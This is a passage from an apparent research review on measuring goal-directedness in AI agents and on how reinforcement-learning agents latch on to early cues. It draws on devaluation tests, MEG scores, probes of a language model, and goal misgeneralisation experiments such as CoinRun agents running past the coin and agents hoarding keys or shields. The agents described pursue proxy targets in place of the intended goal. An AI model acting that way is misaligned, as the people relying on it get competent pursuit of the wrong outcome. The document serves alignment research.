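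Rotating or reflecting the grids did not significantly change the model's performance, so the model was not relying on particular layouts. One model can evidently act mostly to bring about an outcome and still respond to a cue, so a test like this measures how much a model acts for an outcome rather than giving a yes-or-no answer. It also can't show that the model compares outcomes. For example, a robot that ignores colour and responds to anything lying on the floor has a better cue than redness, but it may still be reacting to that cue without comparing outcomes.

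### Making the outcome worthless

Psychologists developed outcome devaluation to deal with this problem in animals. A rat learns that an action brings food. The experimenters then make the food less attractive, either by letting the rat eat its fill or, as *Navigation through the complex world* (2023) describes, by pairing the food with an unpleasant injection of lithium chloride. Then they let the rat act again, but deliver no food. *Predictive representations* (2024) explains that a goal-directed animal should stop, because it no longer wants the outcome, while a habitual one should continue, because nothing has devalued the action itself. The experimenters withhold the food during the test because the rat could otherwise learn from the results that the action was no longer worth taking, and even a habit would fade.

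*The LoCA Regret* (2020) adapted this idea to reinforcement learning, and *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi et al., 2022) simplified it. The environment has two end points, A and B. Reaching A earns a reward of 4 and reaching B earns 2, so the agent learns to head for A from most places. The experimenters then cut the reward at A to 1 and start every session inside a small zone around A that the agent can't leave. The agent can discover the change there, but gains no new experience elsewhere and receives no explicit signal that the task has changed (*Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, 2023). The experimenters then stop the agent from learning and start it from places all over the environment. If it acts for the reward, it should now head for B from everywhere outside the zone.

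Wan and colleagues first tried this on a small grid, with three agents that each learned a model of the environment. All three did about equally well on the original task, but only one switched to B. One of the others failed because it updated its estimates of future reward only for the squares it was visiting. The other failed because it predicted two steps ahead as if it would keep behaving as before. An agent with no model kept going to A, as expected of a habit. It earned more reward than the two agents that failed, because they mostly moved back and forth without reaching either end point.

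PlaNet, which Ngo and colleagues used to illustrate planning towards an internally represented goal, also adapted poorly when it had to control a simulated arm, as did another model-based agent, DreamerV2. An agent can therefore compare predicted outcomes and still fail a devaluation test, for instance because its estimates are out of date, so failing the test is weaker evidence for a habit than passing it is for a goal.

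Passing the test can also mislead, because a neural network uses the same weights in many situations. Training near A may therefore change its behaviour elsewhere even if the network does not compare outcomes. Researchers can estimate this effect by putting an identical copy through the same sessions without changing the reward at A.

The choice of outcome to devalue also matters. A rat that has eaten its fill no longer wants the food, but cutting a robot's score does not necessarily change what the robot is trying to achieve. If it has come to pursue tidiness itself, it may go on tidying for no score, and researchers would mistake that goal for a habit. With a language model, researchers can state that an outcome has become worthless. But Schulz and Scheuber warn that a model trained on human text can produce the response such text makes likely, even without the process that produces it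 in people.

### Blocking the usual route

Devaluation leaves open another possibility, which *Predictive representations* discusses under the name of the successor representation. An agent can store where each action usually leads, and separately store how rewarding each place is. It then calculates the value of action *a* in state *s* as

Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, s′) R(s′),

where *M* is how often the agent expects to visit state *s′* afterwards, with later visits counting for less, and *R* is the reward there.

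Suppose the robot is standing in a doorway with a toy. It has stored that turning left ends with the toy in the chest, worth 10, and that turning right ends with it on a shelf, worth 4. If the chest's value falls to 0, the robot immediately switches to turning right and passes the devaluation test. It does this by combining its old expectations with the new reward, without working out a route. If somebody nails the chest shut instead, turning left no longer puts the toy in the chest, but the robot still calculates the value of turning left as 10. It keeps turning left until it has relearned where its actions lead.

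A planner that knows the chest is shut would choose the shelf. The comparison is fair only if the agent can see or learn about the obstruction and can take another route. According to *Navigation through the complex world*, researchers can identify goal-directed behaviour in animals by changing either what an action brings about or how much the animal wants the result. An agent that responds only to the second kind of change is partly outcome-directed. Running both tests at each checkpoint could reveal that stage.

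### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

Each of these tests uses a different scale, which makes checkpoints hard to compare. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposed a common scale, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It measures how well an agent's behavior can be predicted by assuming that the agent is pursuing some goal.

The goal takes the form of a utility function, *U*, which assigns a number to each outcome. For every level of success that is possible under *U*, MacDermott and colleagues construct the policy that achieves this level but is otherwise as random as possible. These policies form a set, Π_U, that runs from incompetent to perfect pursuit of the goal. The score of an agent with policy π is

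MEG_U(π) = max over π′ in Π_U of E_π[ Σ_D ( log π′(D | Pa_D) − log(1/|dom(D)|) ) ].

Here *D* is a decision, Pa_D is the information available when the agent makes it, and |dom(D)| is the number of options. The calculation finds the policy in the set that best predicts the agent's decisions and measures how much better that policy predicts them than random guessing does.

MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction gives that choice a probability of 0.8. This prediction has an average log-probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always goes away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the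 measure treats always avoiding it as no more accidental than always pursuing it.

A mouse with a simple reflex to follow the smell of cheese would also score 0.69. MEG doesn't measure how an agent arrives at its decisions, so how well it distinguishes heuristics from goals depends on which situations are included in the calculation. Suppose a robot must choose between a chest and a box, and the goal being tested is to put toys out of sight. In training only the chest is open, and a reflex to use the chest scores 0.69. If researchers instead nail the chest shut and open the box in half of the rooms, the reflex succeeds half the time and scores 0, while a robot that always picks the open container still scores 0.69.

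When researchers don't know what the goal might be, they can search a class of utility functions for the one with the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tried this in a small grid world. As they widened the goal region from one square to three, the optimal agent's score for the true reward fell from 37.8 to 16.8, because success became easier and so gave less evidence of a goal. The score from the search stayed between 32 and 36. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a goal narrower than the rewarded one explained its behaviour better. For the robot, researchers could calculate one score for tidiness and another for "red toys in the chest" at every checkpoint, and see when the ranking changes.

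An agent's MEG score depends on which outcomes are considered. If the agent's own actions count as the outcome, any agent that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the highest possible score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore see little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces. They describe MEG as a measure of evidence, so a low score may only mean that the researchers left out the outcome the agent was pursuing.

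### A goal without the skill to pursue it

A low score can also come from a lack of skill. In the same grid world, an agent that acted at random a tenth of the time scored 2.4 for the environment's reward, and one that did so half the time scored 0.20. An early checkpoint might have a goal but pursue it so badly that its behaviour looked almost random. If it also had a few crude heuristics that worked, researchers would see those first and the goal only once its skill improved, even though the goal had been there from the start.

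Wan and colleagues avoid this mistake by not judging agents that never master the original task. That makes sense for comparing finished agents, but it excludes many of the early checkpoints that matter most for studying learning order.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, take the agent's abilities into account instead. They define goal-directedness as how far an agent uses the abilities it has to achieve a given goal:

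GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of its abilities − random performance).

A score of 1 means the agent makes full use of its abilities, even if they are poor, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

Researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, all of which newer models have since overtaken. In the first task, the model had to build the tallest possible two-block tower from a set of three, four or five blocks. The blocks were 5 to 10 cm high, and each measurement had a typical error of 10% of the block's height, but the model could measure as often as it liked and average the results. In the second, the model was given the heights and had to plan two towers as close to equal in height as possible. In the third, it had to build those towers while a fifth of its actions went wrong at random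 and a fifth of the status updates included an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. The fourth task combined measuring, planning and building.

To estimate what each model could do, Everitt and colleagues tested it on each part of these tasks separately, with 30 runs for each task and number of blocks. They then ran 10,000 simulations of a model that made errors of the same size but otherwise chose the best blocks. With four blocks, for example, a random pair averages 15 cm and the tallest pair 17 cm. If a model could measure well enough to average 16.8 cm but its towers averaged 16.2 cm, it would have gained 1.2 cm over a random pair out of a possible 1.8 cm, for a goal-directedness of 0.67.

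No model clearly made full use of its abilities in the two tasks that required measuring. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their scores were uncertain enough that they may have done so. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and then built a poor tower. Longer conversations did not fully explain the drop, since the Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the steps one at a time in a single conversation. Urging Gemini 2.0 Flash to try hard narrowed the gap but did not close it.

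The models ranked in roughly the same order on all the tasks, which suggests that the measure captures something stable about them, though it is less clear what. Everitt and colleagues also counted how often a model measured a block when that was its only task, as a sign of persistence. They caution that language models can get stuck repeating the same output, so the count does not distinguish habitual from deliberate behaviour. The main score depends on the towers rather than the number of measurements, but a habit of measuring every block ten times would still raise it. A low score is also ambiguous, because a model that developers trained to keep its answers short may be trading accuracy for brevity.

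At successive checkpoints, researchers could test the robot's grip, steering and memory separately, then score how fully it uses them. If those skills stay the same and the score rises, the robot's disposition has probably changed. Researchers would have to leave planning out of the list of skills. Otherwise, a robot that can't yet plan would score as if it were fully using its abilities, and researchers would miss the change they want to date.

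### Heuristics that pass every test

The opposite error is to mistake a collection of heuristics for a goal. For any list of tests, there is a list of responses that would pass them all. If the robot met stuck drawers in training, it may have learned to take things to the next container when one won't open. That heuristic would be enough to pass the test with the nailed-down chest.

Testing many new combinations helps only a little. Twenty kinds of room, thirty kinds of object and ten kinds of obstruction make 6,000 combinations. If the robot trained on 600 of them and handles the rest, it can't have a separate response for each combination. But three general rules might be enough: pick up whatever is out of place, take it to the nearest container, and try the next one if that is shut. Researchers could look for a case where these rules lead to a bad result, such as a nursery where the nearest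 open container is a fish tank. A robot that predicts outcomes should avoid the tank, but a robot with an added rule against putting things in fish tanks would avoid it too.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read information from a network's activations, the values it computes while processing an input. Arghal and colleagues used one to reconstruct the grid from the activations of their agent, GPT-OSS-20B. It identified about 70% of squares correctly, and up to 75.7% on the 11-by-11 grids, compared with 39.1% for a simpler, linear probe. It nearly always found the goal, but often labeled the squares around it as the goal too.

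Of the model's moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% on average would have been right on the reconstructed map. Those mistakes may come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than the lack of a goal, which would be useful to know when an early checkpoint performs poorly. Some of the agreement is probably chance, since two of the four possible moves are often optimal on an open grid.

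Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves. Before the model had reasoned about the problem, the probe got the next five moves all correct in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. This is some evidence of a plan, but an agent that applies consistent heuristics would also move predictably, and a probe could guess some of the path from the positions of the agent and the goal. Arghal and colleagues had some reason to think the probe wasn't solving the maze itself, because larger probes did not consistently do better.

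The more serious difficulty is that a network can contain information without using it. Arghal and colleagues replaced a model's activations with ones from a grid where the agent or the goal was in a different place. Doing this in a single layer, at the positions where the probes had read the map, did not change the model's move. The move changed only when they replaced activations in every layer at once, and only at the positions of the grid text or just before the move. The probe results therefore show that the model contained information about the goal, but not that this information controlled its actions. Better evidence would come from changing what a checkpoint predicts about an outcome and seeing its action change to match.

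### The objection that nobody can measure goals objectively

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no method can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a goal-directedness score describes how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself.

If there is no cheese, a mouse wandering at random can't be told apart from one looking for cheese. When a mouse does approach cheese, it's still unclear whether it wants that piece or any piece, to eat it now or later, or simply not to be hungry. With two mice, each may base its choice on what it expects the other to do, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable.

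MEG gives an agent a score of 0 for any goal it can't affect, so the case without cheese is not much of a problem for it. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge this score, but object that every behaviour then counts as equally goal-directed. That is the right result if the score measures evidence, since a room without cheese provides no evidence. The case of the two mice is a better objection, but it concerns agents that respond to each other, so it doesn't apply to a robot alone in a nursery.

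No description of the mouse's goal is complete, because somebody can always describe it more finely. But researchers who study learning order only need to decide between particular hypotheses, such as "puts red things in the chest" and "makes rooms tidy", and they can build rooms where the two predict different actions. The result depends on which hypotheses, outcomes and rooms they choose, but another laboratory that makes the same choices should get the same result. This is enough to compare checkpoints, though not to justify a single score for how goal-directed a system is in general.

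Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that probes can find goals, since different networks may realise the same goal in different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and gave the raw weights to another classifier. It did no better than chance at identifying which task a network had learned. But very different weights can compute the same function, and the classifier's input did not include the networks' activations or outputs. Sorting points into two classes is also very different from pursuing an outcome. Still, the experiment is a reason not to assume that a probe trained on one checkpoint will work on the next.

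They still accept that these measures may be useful if researchers state their assumptions, and they recommend watching how agents behave over time in realistic simulations. Testing a robot in altered rooms at successive checkpoints is close to what they propose.

### One robot, three checkpoints, four tests

Suppose the robot's makers save copies after 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 sessions and give each copy four tests.

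- **Cue:** A red rug lies where it belongs, and a blue ball lies on the floor where it doesn't.
- **Devaluation:** In a short extra phase, every session starts at the chest with a toy already in the robot's gripper, and the robot learns that toys in the chest now lower its score. The makers then freeze learning and start it at the door.
- **Route:** The robot carries a toy into a room with a chest and a box, only one of which is open.
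- **Internal edit:** The makers find activations that seem to predict how tidy the room will be after each action, and alter them to favour a different container.

| Test | Red-object reflex | Large set of heuristics | Tidiness objective, weak skills | Tidiness objective, good skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue | Grabs the rug | Takes the ball | Heads for the ball, may drop it | Takes the ball |
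| Devaluation | Carries red toys to the chest | Carries toys to the chest | Heads elsewhere, may not get there | Puts toys elsewhere |
| Route | Goes to the chest, open or not | Finds the open container in familiar kinds of room | Heads for the open container, may miss | Finds the open container in any room |
| Internal edit | No change | No change | Changes direction | Changes container |

The prediction for devaluation assumes that a robot with a tidiness objective takes its standard of tidiness from the score. The makers get these invented results:

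| Result | 1,000 sessions | 10,000 sessions | 100,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes for the blue ball | 8% | 91% | 97% |
| Still carries toys to the chest after devaluation | 94% | 88% | 11% |
| Chooses the open container | 50% | 80% | 98% |
| Changes container after the edit | 0% | 3% | 76% |

The copy from 1,000 sessions seems to grab red objects by reflex, but its makers first have to rule out a lack of skill. When they put it next to a blue ball with nothing red in view, it picks the ball up in most trials, so it was probably able to take the ball when it grabbed the rug instead. When they hold it over an open box, it hardly ever lets go of the toy, so its failure to use the box is weak evidence about its goals.

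By 10,000 sessions, the robot chooses the open container 80% of the time, which gives a MEG of 0.19. The 80% is an average of 95% in the twenty familiar kinds of room and 65% in greenhouses, a gap we would expect if the robot had learned a large set of heuristics. A planner with outdated estimates would also fail the devaluation test, but the internal edit counts against that explanation unless the makers altered the wrong activations.

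The copy from 100,000 sessions chooses the open container 98% of the time, for a MEG of 0.60, and does nearly as well in greenhouses. An identical copy that went through the extra phase with its old scores still uses the chest, so the new scores, not the extra training, caused the change. Heuristics could produce the first three results, but they would not easily explain why changing a predicted outcome changes the robot's choice. The tests still don't show what the goal is, because a robot whose goal is clear floors would behave the same way in all four. Its makers could check whether that is its goal by putting it in a greenhouse where the potted plants belong on the floor.

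## How reinforcement-learning agents latch on to early cues

A reinforcement-learning agent produces its own training data. If it picks up a cue early, acting on that cue changes which situations it meets and which rewards it can learn from next.

The basic method, REINFORCE, which Elliott and colleagues used for their cheese-seeking agent, repeats one cycle. The agent plays a batch of episodes, choosing actions at random according to its current probabilities. A program then works out how much reward followed each action and changes the network's weights, *w*, in the direction

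∇R(w) = E[ Σ_t r_t ∇ log π_w(a_t | o_t) ].

Here π_w(a_t | o_t) is the probability that the policy gave to action a_t after observation o_t, and r_t is the total reward from then until the end of the episode, with later rewards counting for less. The gradient ∇ log π_w is the change in the weights that would make the action more likely. Because the formula multiplies this gradient by r_t, actions that precede a large reward become much more likely, while an episode without reward leaves the weights unchanged. The agent then plays another batch of episodes with its new probabilities.

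An update changes weights that the network uses in many situations, so it affects every situation with the same features. If the robot was facing a window when it dropped the ball into the chest, the update also strengthens any response to the window that contributed to the action. Only later episodes in which the robot faces the window without being rewarded, or is rewarded without facing the window, can undo this.

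### How "move right" gets ahead of "reach the coin"

In a hypothetical platform game, an agent can move right or jump, and an episode lasts three moves. In nine levels out of ten, a coin lies on the floor three squares to the right of where the agent starts. In the tenth, the coin sits on a ledge, and the agent has to move right twice and then jump to reach it. The agent can see the coin only from the square next to it or below it.

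An untrained agent picks each move at random, so it gets the coin in one in eight episodes on either kind of level. In 80 episodes it succeeds about ten times, and in nine of those the coin is on the floor. Across the ten successes, the agent moves right 29 times and jumps once.

Suppose the policy has only two weights. One, *b*, is a constant tendency to move right, and the other, *c*, is a tendency to go for a coin in view. The chance of moving right is σ(b) when no coin is visible, σ(b + c) when a coin lies ahead and σ(b − c) when one is overhead, where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Both weights start at zero. The first update, averaged over many episodes, raises *b* 2.8 times as much as *c*. With a learning rate of 1, the agent then develops like this:

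| | Untrained | After 10 updates | After about 300 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves right with no coin in view | 50% | 91% | over 99% |
| Takes a floor coin when next to it | 50% | 95% | over 99% |
| Jumps for a ledge coin when below it | 50% | 17% | 2% |

The agent becomes much worse at getting coins on ledges than it was when it moved at random. It now reaches the square below the ledge almost every time, but it jumps so rarely that it gets the coin in only about one in 44 ledge levels. As a result, it gets little of the experience that would correct this habit.

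After that the trend reverses. The agent already gets nearly every floor coin, so those levels provide almost no further learning signal, and most of the remaining signal comes from the few ledge coins it does take. It still needs several hundred more updates to get back to 50%. If every level had its coin on the floor, the trend would never reverse. A real network also has to learn to recognise a coin, so it will probably learn "reach the coin" even later, since a constant tendency to move right is easier to learn.

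### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran the full-scale version in CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts on the left, has to avoid enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. The researchers trained agents on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, then tested them on levels with the coin placed at random. The agents still ran skilfully to the end of the level, and mostly ignored the coin on the way. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent in a new situation competently pursues something other than the intended goal.

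The coin still had some influence, since the agents missed it less often than they would have if it had been invisible. When the researchers put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agents missed it far less often, and raising that percentage reduced the misses further.

In these levels, running right looks the same as heading for the end wall. Langosco and colleagues therefore built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran on through it every time, so direction was the cue that controlled its movements.

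In CoinRun, the agent's critic, the part that estimates future reward, learned a different cue from the policy, although both learned from the same rewards. The critic gave its highest estimates to positions at the end of the level, just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. An agent that followed its critic would have stopped at the wall or turned back. This difference matters for the account in *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*, in which the critic's estimates pass reinforcement back from later actions to earlier ones.

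All these tests used fully trained agents. They show that the agents ended training moving right rather than going for the coin, and the 2% result shows that a little contrary evidence can change that outcome. The experiment doesn't show whether the agents given that evidence first learned to run right and later stopped, or went for the coin from early on.

The share of contrary evidence an agent needs before it stops relying on a cue varies a good deal from task to task. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents in mazes where the cheese was usually in the top-left corner, and varied the share of levels with cheese elsewhere from one in 100,000 to one in ten. With ordinary training, the finished agents still went to the corner unless about 10% of levels had the cheese somewhere else. In another task, where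 the cheese usually lay on a dish, separating the two in about 1% of levels was enough to keep agents from going to the dish instead.

Agents may keep following the wrong cue partly because doing so barely lowers their return. If returns run from 0 to 1 and the two cues disagree in a share α of levels, an agent that always follows the wrong cue loses at most α in average return. At α = 0.01 it is within 0.01 of perfect, so training that stops slightly short of perfection may leave it there. This limits how much return the wrong cue can lose but doesn't predict which cue an agent will learn. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also found that substantially longer training made agents slightly more robust in the dish task, which suggests that some were still unlearning the wrong cue when ordinary training stopped. In most of their tests, choosing levels on which the agent does badly lowered the share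 of disagreeing levels needed for it to learn the right cue.

### Rewards that come later

The formula credits an action with all the reward that follows it, so an agent can learn to pursue something that never brings reward directly. In the keys-and-chests task of Langosco and colleagues, an agent moved through a maze and collected keys, which it used up opening chests. Only opening a chest earned reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so nearly every key led to a reward, and the shortage of keys limited how much reward the agent could get.

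The researchers then reversed the proportions, so that half the keys were useless. The agent made detours to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, which only delayed its reward. The game displayed collected keys in the top right corner of the screen, and the agent sometimes spent the rest of the episode trying to reach them. An agent that collected keys only to open chests would not do this. Abdel Sadek and colleagues repeated the task with three keys and ten chests in most training mazes, and again found that about 10% of levels had to have the opposite proportions before ordinary training produced the intended behaviour. Both results come from agents that had finished training.

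*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar attachment to shields in an agent that moved around a grid, earning a reward of 1 for each apple and losing 1 whenever a monster caught it. A shield earned nothing, but if a monster ran into an agent carrying one, both the monster and the shield disappeared. The best policy was to collect shields while monsters remained and apples once they were gone.

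One agent trained on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were nearly always present. In test episodes of 200 steps, it often destroyed every monster and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Once the monsters were gone, agents trained on episodes of 100 or 200 steps picked up shields at about the same rate as a random agent. The short episodes contained information that could have separated the two aims, since the agent ate some apples and never earned a reward for a shield. But they contained hardly any situations in which overvaluing shields reduced its reward.

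Even this agent collected apples as well as shields, and its behaviour lay between the two extremes. Shah and colleagues compared finished agents that had been trained differently. Their comparison shows that episode length determines which cue an agent can rely on and still do well, but not when the agent began to favour shields.

### Red, green and luck

If agents latch on to the cue that is easiest to learn, researchers should be able to predict which cue an agent will follow. To compare colour with shape, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. In 102 trials, excluding mazes where the line blocked the way to the gem, the agent went to the gem 89% of the time. The obvious explanation is that the pixels already encode colour, while a network has to learn to detect shape.

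Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, studied this using over 1,000 agents and more than 10 million test episodes. They first found a flaw in the original images. Shrinking them to the agent's input size made lines invisible about half the time, but gems only about a fifth of the time. They redrew both objects, reduced the maze to five by five squares and removed its dead ends, which cut a training run from 40 hours to 40 minutes of processor time.

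They then trained 100 agents to find a yellow line, varying only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the choice of levels. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, most agents still strongly preferred the gem. When the line was green instead of red, many agents chose it, although others still chose the gem.

The agents were responding to color rather than shape. An image reaches the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A yellow object is bright in both the red and green grids, so an agent can find a yellow line using either. An agent that relies on the green grid will also go for a green line, which an agent that relies on the red grid can't easily see. On plain black backgrounds, agents trained on yellow lines split roughly evenly between choosing red lines and choosing green ones. That choice explained 56% of the variation in agents'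 preference for yellow gems over red lines.

Most agents favoured colour over shape, as availability would suggest, but which part of the colour an agent used depended largely on chance. This fits Kunin and colleagues' theory, in which a network's starting weights affect what it learns first. Of 512 agents that learned to find a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested all their agents after training, so it's unknown whether an agent came to rely on a colour channel in its first few updates or more gradually.

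### Changing one thing in a familiar game

The tasks so far were built to contain a misleading cue. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on ordinary Atari games instead. The agents had trained for 200 million frames on the standard versions. The researchers altered values in the games' memory, for example to change a colour or remove an enemy. Most changes should have made the game easier.

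In Pong, the computer's paddle follows the ball up and down, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's. Earlier work had found that agents rely on this cue. Blüml and colleagues made the computer's paddle stand still whenever the ball was travelling towards the agent. The ball was still in full view and the opponent was no better, but agents that depended on the paddle did worse. Maps of which pixels mattered to an agent would not have revealed this dependence, because they highlight the ball as well as both paddles.

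Across 17 games and some 30 variations, every type of agent did worse on the altered games. IMPALA, the most robust of the standard designs, lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games that people also played. Over 120 people each practised the original version of one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played both versions. They scored higher on the altered version in 13 of the 15 games. Agents that receive a list of objects instead of raw pixels coped with new colours, but most changes to the rules of play still lowered their scores sharply.

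A fall in score is weaker evidence than the behaviour in CoinRun. The Pong result points to a particular cue because the change removed that cue and little else. With many other changes, an agent may do badly because the altered images disturb its perception or because its movements no longer suit the timing, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which. IMPALA still beat the human benchmark on average in the altered games, so it can't have been relying on shortcuts for everything. The researchers tested only finished agents, so a drop in score doesn't show whether an agent learned a heuristic early or late in training.

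### Is "go to the corner" a heuristic or a goal?

Researchers often say that these agents have the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues deliberately use "goal" in a weak sense, in which behaviour is consistent with a goal if it performs the corresponding task well in a given setting. The agent does not need to represent the goal internally, so a good enough heuristic counts as a goal under this definition.

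Langosco and colleagues proposed a stricter test of whether a path is better explained by an agent heading for some target or by a "device", a fixed rule that turns observations into actions. They tried it on a 20-by-20 grid, using paths that went to where the goal used to be. The test assigned these paths a probability of 0.9999 of coming from an agent. But the researchers had constructed the paths themselves, and the only devices they considered were rules that react to the type of square directly ahead. A table listing which way to go from each square would produce the same paths without comparing any outcomes.

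Moving right in CoinRun looks like a heuristic by this report's definition, because an agent trying to reach the end of the level would have had no reason to continue past the wall. On the open grid used by Elliott and colleagues, an agent that habitually moves up and left will reach the corner from anywhere, so it doesn't need a goal to get there either.

Mazes are a harder case because each one has new walls and no fixed direction leads to the corner. An agent that reliably gets there can adapt to a blocked route, but a devaluation test is difficult to run on it because its weights are frozen and it has no memory. It can't learn during the test that the corner has become worthless, so continuing to go there doesn't prove that it is acting out of habit.

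In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked inside an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained on mazes with the cheese somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When the cheese could be anywhere, the agent went to it in some mazes and to the top right corner in others. Mini and colleagues gathered about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split at some square. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. A statistical model predicted the agent's choice correctly 82.4% of the time using three distances: from the cheese to the corner, from the splitting square to the cheese in steps, and from the splitting square to the cheese in a straight line.

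The straight-line distance to the cheese affected the agent's choice even when the walking distance was the same. A planner's choice should depend only on the walking distance, because it can't go through walls. The cheese seems to attract the agent when it is visually close, much as a shard is supposed to become active in a particular context. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals, each active in some contexts. The figures also fit a single rule that weighs the pull of the cheese against the pull of the corner, and the model's errors allow for other influences.

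They then tested whether the agent used its information about the cheese. About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels, which are grids of activations laid out like the maze, tracked where the cheese was. They replaced the values in those channels with values from a different maze. The agent's most likely move at the dividing square changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. When they raised just one of the 32,768 activations at that depth, the agent often headed for the matching spot in the maze, though it sometimes ignored the edit, as it sometimes ignored real cheese. Moving the cheese itself steered the agent better than editing all 11 channels, so other parts of the network must track the cheese too.

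This is better evidence of a goal than Arghal and colleagues had for their language model, where editing the layer in which they had found a map didn't change the next move. The maze network contains something like an adjustable target, and it finds a way there in unfamiliar mazes. In the table of four combinations, seeking the cheese is closer to a narrow goal than to a narrow reflex. The evidence for seeking the corner is only behavioural, because the edited channels track cheese. Neither result shows that the network predicts where its moves will lead and compares the outcomes, since it could instead have learned a general rule for getting from one marked square to another. And because Mini and colleagues studied a network that was already trained, their results don't show whether it learned to seek the corner before the cheese.

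### What agents do while they are still learning

There is little direct evidence about whether agents learn narrow heuristics or broad goals first. Langosco and colleagues plotted their agents' average return during training, but an agent can have a low return on a test level either because it follows the wrong cue or because it hasn't yet learned to play. Two other studies tracked what agents did during training.

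In one experiment, Shah and colleagues put an agent on a grid where it earned reward by chopping down trees. The trees grew back, but more slowly when fewer were left. The agent learned continuously, and the world never reset. At several points in training, the researchers measured how strongly the agent tended to chop when a given number of trees were standing, on a scale where 0 was about the same as a random agent and 1 meant chopping as greedily as possible.

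At first, the agent was so bad at chopping that it usually had about ten trees around it, and any improvement in chopping brought more reward. It became good at chopping and kept going even when only one to three trees remained. Most of the grids lost all their trees, and reward stayed close to zero for a long time. The agent then learned to leave the last few trees alone, and the trees recovered. In the end, it rarely chopped until there were at least seven trees.

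The agent learned an indiscriminate response first and a more selective one later, after its own success had created a situation in which the first response failed. When the researchers changed the rules so that trees could die out for good, the agent still chopped them all down, and then had no way to learn better. The more selective response needn't involve a goal, however, since "chop when there are seven or more trees" is still a heuristic, with a condition attached.

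In the other study, by Elliott and colleagues, the agent first wandered up and left, then headed for the corner, and finally sought the cheese. They repeated the experiment 14 or 15 times in each of twelve settings, which varied the discount rate (three values) and the share of levels with randomly placed cheese (40% to 70%). A program classified the agent's stage from its probability of each move in all 14,520 possible positions. In every setting, the agents quickly reached the first stage, in which their behaviour didn't depend on where anything was. For 25 agents in one setting, estimated complexity averaged 28 in the first stage, 126 in the second and 329 in the third.

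How long the agents kept wandering up and left depended on the discount rate, which sets how much reward an agent loses by taking longer. After ten wasted moves, an agent keeps 74% of the reward at a rate of 0.97 and 90% at 0.99. Agents with the 0.99 rate lost less reward by wandering, and they took longer to reach the corner stage, if they reached it at all. When the cheese was placed randomly in at least 60% of levels, agents skipped the corner stage and went directly from wandering to seeking the cheese.

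The agents' early habits also depended on what the levels rewarded. Elliott and colleagues point out that if the cheese is equally likely to be anywhere in every level, an agent has no reason to favour the corner and won't go through stages of doing so. In these experiments, agents learned a crude response first because it already earned a good part of the reward. The number of crude responses they learned before cheese-seeking varied with the discount rate and the mix of levels.

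## Whether early learning persists and blocks later goals

The order in which an agent learns things affects the finished agent only if some of the early learning remains. If later training removed every trace of the robot's habit of boxing red things, the habit would explain the robot's early behavior, but the robot would have ended up the same without it.

Persisting and blocking later learning are separate effects, because an early habit may persist without blocking later learning, and it may do damage that remains after the habit is gone.

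### How one feature can starve another

A network that learns to classify usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gives to the correct answer. With two possible answers, each example contributes to the learning signal in proportion to 1 − *p*, whichever feature the network relies on. If the robot's network already identifies out-of-place toys by their redness with 99% confidence, every other feature of those toys gets a fiftieth of the signal it would have got at the start, when *p* was about 0.5. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation and described how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones.

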